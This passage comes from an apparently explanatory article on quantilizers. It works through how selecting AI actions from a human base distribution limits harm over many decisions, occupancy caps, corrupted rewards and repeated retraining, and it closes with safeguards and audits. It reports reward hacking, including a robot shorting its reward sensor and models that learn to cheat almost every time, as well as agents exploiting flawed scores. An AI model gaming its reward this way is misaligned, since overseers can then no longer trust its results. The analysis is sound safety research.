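| Problems | Score only: best N, then 512 | Penalty only: best N, then 512 | Score minus penalty: best N, then 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
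| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Selecting by score alone got much worse at large N, and the penalty prevented most of the decline. The paper's claim that accuracy keeps improving with N on GSM8K is slightly too strong, since its figures fall from 82.6% to 81.1%. Its reported 15.5% improvement over the reward model compares the best result using the penalty to the final result without it. When both are measured at N = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

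On the two harder sets, selecting by the penalty alone, which means taking the most ordinary of the 512 answers, worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model's score. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

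Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they didn't test that. It may well help against bizarre acts that exploit a flaw in the score. It could make rule-skirting worse, though, because the penalty favors typical acts, and a common breach is typical. At an empty junction where 86% of drivers fail to stop, an agent that copied the most typical of ten sampled drivers would roll through almost every time.

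## What happens over many decisions and many rounds of training?

The cost bound covers a single decision, but a courier makes hundreds a day. Developers also often train a new model on outputs selected from the last one, and then select again. Simple arithmetic helps explain Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### A hundred small selections

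Suppose people commit a borderline act in 0.1% of their decisions, and a task takes 100 independent decisions. The chance that a person commits the act at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A 0.1-quantilizer that selects at every step can commit it in up to 1% of decisions, which raises the chance to as much as 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The expected number of borderline acts per task rises from 0.1 to at most 1, which is still at most a factor of 10. If hidden costs add up, and the agent's choices don't affect which situations it meets later, the original cost bound holds for a task of any length. But the tenfold cap no longer holds for combinations of acts. Because each step can make a choice ten times as likely, a particular sequence of 100 choices can become 10^100 times as likely as it is among people.

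Alternatively, the agent could draw complete plans from the base distribution, rank them by total score and pick one from the top tenth. Each plan is then at most ten times as likely as it is among people. But 9.5% of human plans contain the borderline act, so up to 95% of the agent's plans could contain it. The table assumes that the score favors the borderline act as strongly as possible.

| Borderline acts in a plan | People | Selecting each step | Selecting whole plans |
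|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| Exactly one | 9.1% | 37.0% | 90.6% |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 26.4% | 4.6% |
| Five or more | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 290 | 1 in 1.4 million |

The expected number of breaches is 1 under both methods. Selecting each step produces more plans with no breaches, so it is the better choice if a single breach is serious. Selecting whole plans is far safer if the harm comes from breaches accumulating, because it very rarely produces a plan that people would almost never follow.

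The drawback of selecting whole plans is a much lower score. Suppose the scores at each step are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent always keeps the top tenth of whatever it ranks:

| What the agent ranks | Average total score | Cap on any complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation) | 50 | 1 |
| Whole plans of 100 steps | 55 | 10 |
| Blocks of 10 steps | 66 | 10^10 |
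| Single steps | 95 | 10^100 |

Good and bad steps average out over a long plan, so the best tenth of plans is barely better than the rest. To reach a score of 95 by ranking whole plans, the agent would need a q of about 10^−88. If it instead selects each step separately, keeping the cap on a whole plan at 10 requires a q of 0.977 per step, which gives a score of only 51. On a long task like this one, a designer can't get both a small cap and a high score.

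### Situations that people never reach

The 63% figure assumes that the base distribution's rate of borderline acts stays at 0.1%, but each choice affects what comes next. Suppose a courier can take an extra parcel at each stop, one courier in ten does so, and this option scores highest. A human courier takes the extra parcel at six stops in a row about once in a million rounds. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time and ends up with an overloaded van.

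A record of 100,000 human rounds probably contains no example of that van, so the designer can't use the base's borderline rate to predict how people would drive it. A model that imitates people has to extrapolate, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests that its predictions may include high-scoring plans that no person would follow. An agent that selected whole plans would reach this situation in at most one round in 100,000.

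Carey selected whole games in this way. But the trained networks still chose their moves one at a time, so errors in imitation could take them into positions no recorded player had reached.

### A cap on where the agent spends its time

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has a formulation that avoids both extremes by limiting how much more often the agent gets into any situation than people do.

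The task is a Markov decision process with a finite set of situations. The agent's act in one situation sets the probabilities of the next. Each situation has a reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative and adds up over time. The designer assumes only that people's average penalty is at most 1. The agent then looks for the way of acting with the highest guaranteed value of its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η sets how much penalties matter.

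In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the situation that the agent visits most disproportionately. If Z(s) is the share of time spent in situation s, the guaranteed value is

average reward − η · max over s of Z_agent(s) / Z_people(s)

For example, let rewards run from 0 to 1 and η be 0.01. Imitating people gives a score of at least −0.01, so the agent will never choose a way of acting whose largest ratio is above 101, which would score lower even with a perfect reward of 1. An agent that spent a tenth of its time in a situation where people spend one ten-millionth of theirs would have a ratio of a million. Visiting a situation that people never reach would make the ratio infinite, so the agent never does.

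Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, this agent doesn't generally sample from a top fraction of anything, because it may have to pass through some situations to reach others. If rewards lose value at a constant rate over time, the best policy depends only on the current situation, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

The guarantee requires the designer to know how the environment responds to each act and how much time people spend in each situation. It also assumes the penalty depends only on the current situation. If the harm comes from a fifth breach in one round, the designer must include the number of breaches so far in the description of each situation, which greatly increases the number of situations. Like every cap of this kind, it does little about breaches people commit very often.

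### When the reward signal is sometimes wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that learn from a reward signal that is wrong, or "corrupt", in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

Their simplest quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every situation, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Its base distribution gives every situation equal probability, so it doesn't use human behavior.

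If a share x of situations is corrupt and the threshold is 1 − √x, the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

1 − (1 − √x)²

When 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that every corrupt situation passes the threshold and is worth nothing, while the others that pass are worth only the threshold. Raising the threshold increases the minimum value of the uncorrupted situations that pass, but fewer of them pass, so corrupt situations make up a larger share. The best compromise is a threshold of 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of situations that are corrupt.

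The bound needs four assumptions:

- the designer knows a limit on the number of corrupt situations;
- the agent can get from any situation to any other;
- it can stay wherever it likes;
- good situations are common, so that, for example, at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

The bound is weak if corruption is as common as human rule-skirting. The shortfall could be 0.40 if 5% of situations are corrupt and 0.80 if 30% are.

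Most agents can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also analyze agents that have to keep moving. They warn against simply sampling from the high-reward policies, because many of these may get their reward from the same corrupt situation. The warning also applies to quantilizing over whole plans. If every high-scoring delivery round uses the same bus lane, a round chosen at random from among them will use it too.

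Their remedy is to collect policies that get their reward from non-overlapping sets of situations and favor those with larger sets. The resulting bound is often weak, because an agent that travels between rewards spends little time at any of them. They also call the procedure impractical, since the agent would have to evaluate every possible policy.

One experiment tested quantilizing in a small grid world. The grid had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

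| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The ordinary learner got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better when there were several goal tiles, but their results varied widely between runs.

The results with one goal tile are hard to explain. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the agents should have performed equally well. Choosing evenly between them would average 0.45, but the agent with a threshold of 0.8 got only 0.05. Everitt and colleagues don't account for this, and the program they ran may not have matched the agent in their theory.

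### Training the next base on selected outputs

Selection can also repeat through training. Choosing the best of many outputs takes a lot of compute, so developers may train a new model to produce outputs like the chosen ones directly. If they then select from the new model's outputs, they are no longer selecting from the original base distribution.

If each round of selection triples the rate of borderline acts (a lift of 3), a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7% and, after four rounds, 8.1%. The largest lift that q = 10% allows is 10, which could make every act borderline after three rounds. The rate can't keep tripling, because it can't exceed 100%. If selection instead triples the odds of a borderline act each round, the rate reaches about 42% after six rounds and 69% after seven.

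If each new model reproduces the selected acts exactly and the score doesn't change, two rounds at q = 0.1 are the same as one round at q = 0.01, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Four rounds are the same as one at q = 0.0001. A designer who thinks of each round as mild selection is therefore selecting very strongly overall.

In the courier example, this goes wrong within two rounds. After one round at q = 0.1, the agent drives across the square 10% of the time. If a new model learns to imitate this agent and the designer selects its top tenth, the next agent drives across the square every time. Over the two rounds, the borderline rate goes from 30% to 50% to zero, while the average hidden cost rises from 1.55 to 12 to 100.

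Real models also add their own errors. Suppose each new model gives 0.01% of its probability to harmful acts that its training data never contained. If the score ranks these acts at the top, they could make up 0.1% of choices after the first selection, 1.1% after the second, 11% after the third and 100% after the fourth.

Repeated selection in reinforcement learning can take a rare behavior this far. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models on data containing 1.2% cheats, and after reinforcement learning both cheated almost every time. If the models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate of 1.2%, seven triplings of the odds would produce about that much growth. Reinforcement learning updates a model continually, so we can't calculate a lift for each round of selecting and retraining from these runs. The lift probably wouldn't be constant, since Deng and colleagues found that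 the starting rate alone didn't determine when an exploit took over.

### Letting each round set the next round's standards

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* also lets the score change between rounds. The design selects among question-answering systems, starting from a trusted distribution and a scoring method that people supply. After each selection, the designer samples two of the resulting systems, asks one for a new scoring method and the other for a new trusted distribution, and selects again. The hope is that each round's systems will judge the next round better than people could.

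Demski has doubts about the design because each selection can multiply the chance of catastrophe by up to 1/q again, so the bound weakens until it guarantees nothing. A poor scoring method in one round can also select a poor system, which then proposes the next scoring method, and nothing in the process reliably corrects the drift.

The bound might survive if the system became much better at recognizing catastrophes with each round. A commenter suggests continuing only when the next system is clearly better, for instance when it halves the chance of catastrophe. If the trusted distribution has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and q = 10%, the first round has a risk of at most 1%. If each later round halves the risk, the total stays below 2% over any number of rounds. But the earlier systems estimate the risk, so one bad estimate can defeat the rule.

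The same drift could affect judgments about borderline acts. If a system learns what is normal from a distribution in which 8% of acts skirt a rule, it may score such acts more leniently than people did when the rate was 0.1%.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to make every selection from the original base, so that the cap never rises above 1/q. This restricts what the agent can achieve, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn thinks quantilizing a fixed model probably couldn't compete with training a bigger model for longer.

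A designer can avoid some of the computation by training a student model on the selected outputs and using it only to act. As long as the student is never used as the next base distribution, the cap is still 1/q, apart from the student's own errors.

Developers who do want to update the base can mix in original human records. If a quarter of each round's training data consists of selected outputs and the lift is 3, the borderline rate in the base levels off at 0.3%, and selection raises that to 0.9%. If half the data consists of selected outputs, the rate grows by about half each round. For the rate to level off, the share of selected outputs has to stay below 1 divided by the lift. The maximum lift for q = 10% is 10, so at that lift the share has to stay below a tenth. Most of the training data is then ordinary human conduct, so the agent improves slowly.

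Filtering the selected outputs before each retraining also works if the detector is good enough. With a lift of 3, the detector has to catch more than two-thirds of the borderline acts among the selected outputs to stop their rate from growing, and with a lift of 10, more than 90%. The borderline acts that get selected are the ones that score well, and detectors are likely to miss those more often than average.

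Auditing the borderline rate after each round can show whether these measures are working. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, a designer could examine 5,000 acts and raise the alarm if ten or more are borderline. This test misses the increase about 7% of the time and gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. But the judge has to be very accurate, since wrongly flagging even 1% of clean acts would add about 50 false cases to the five real ones expected at the original rate. The audit also has to cover severe acts, or the courier's second round would pass it.
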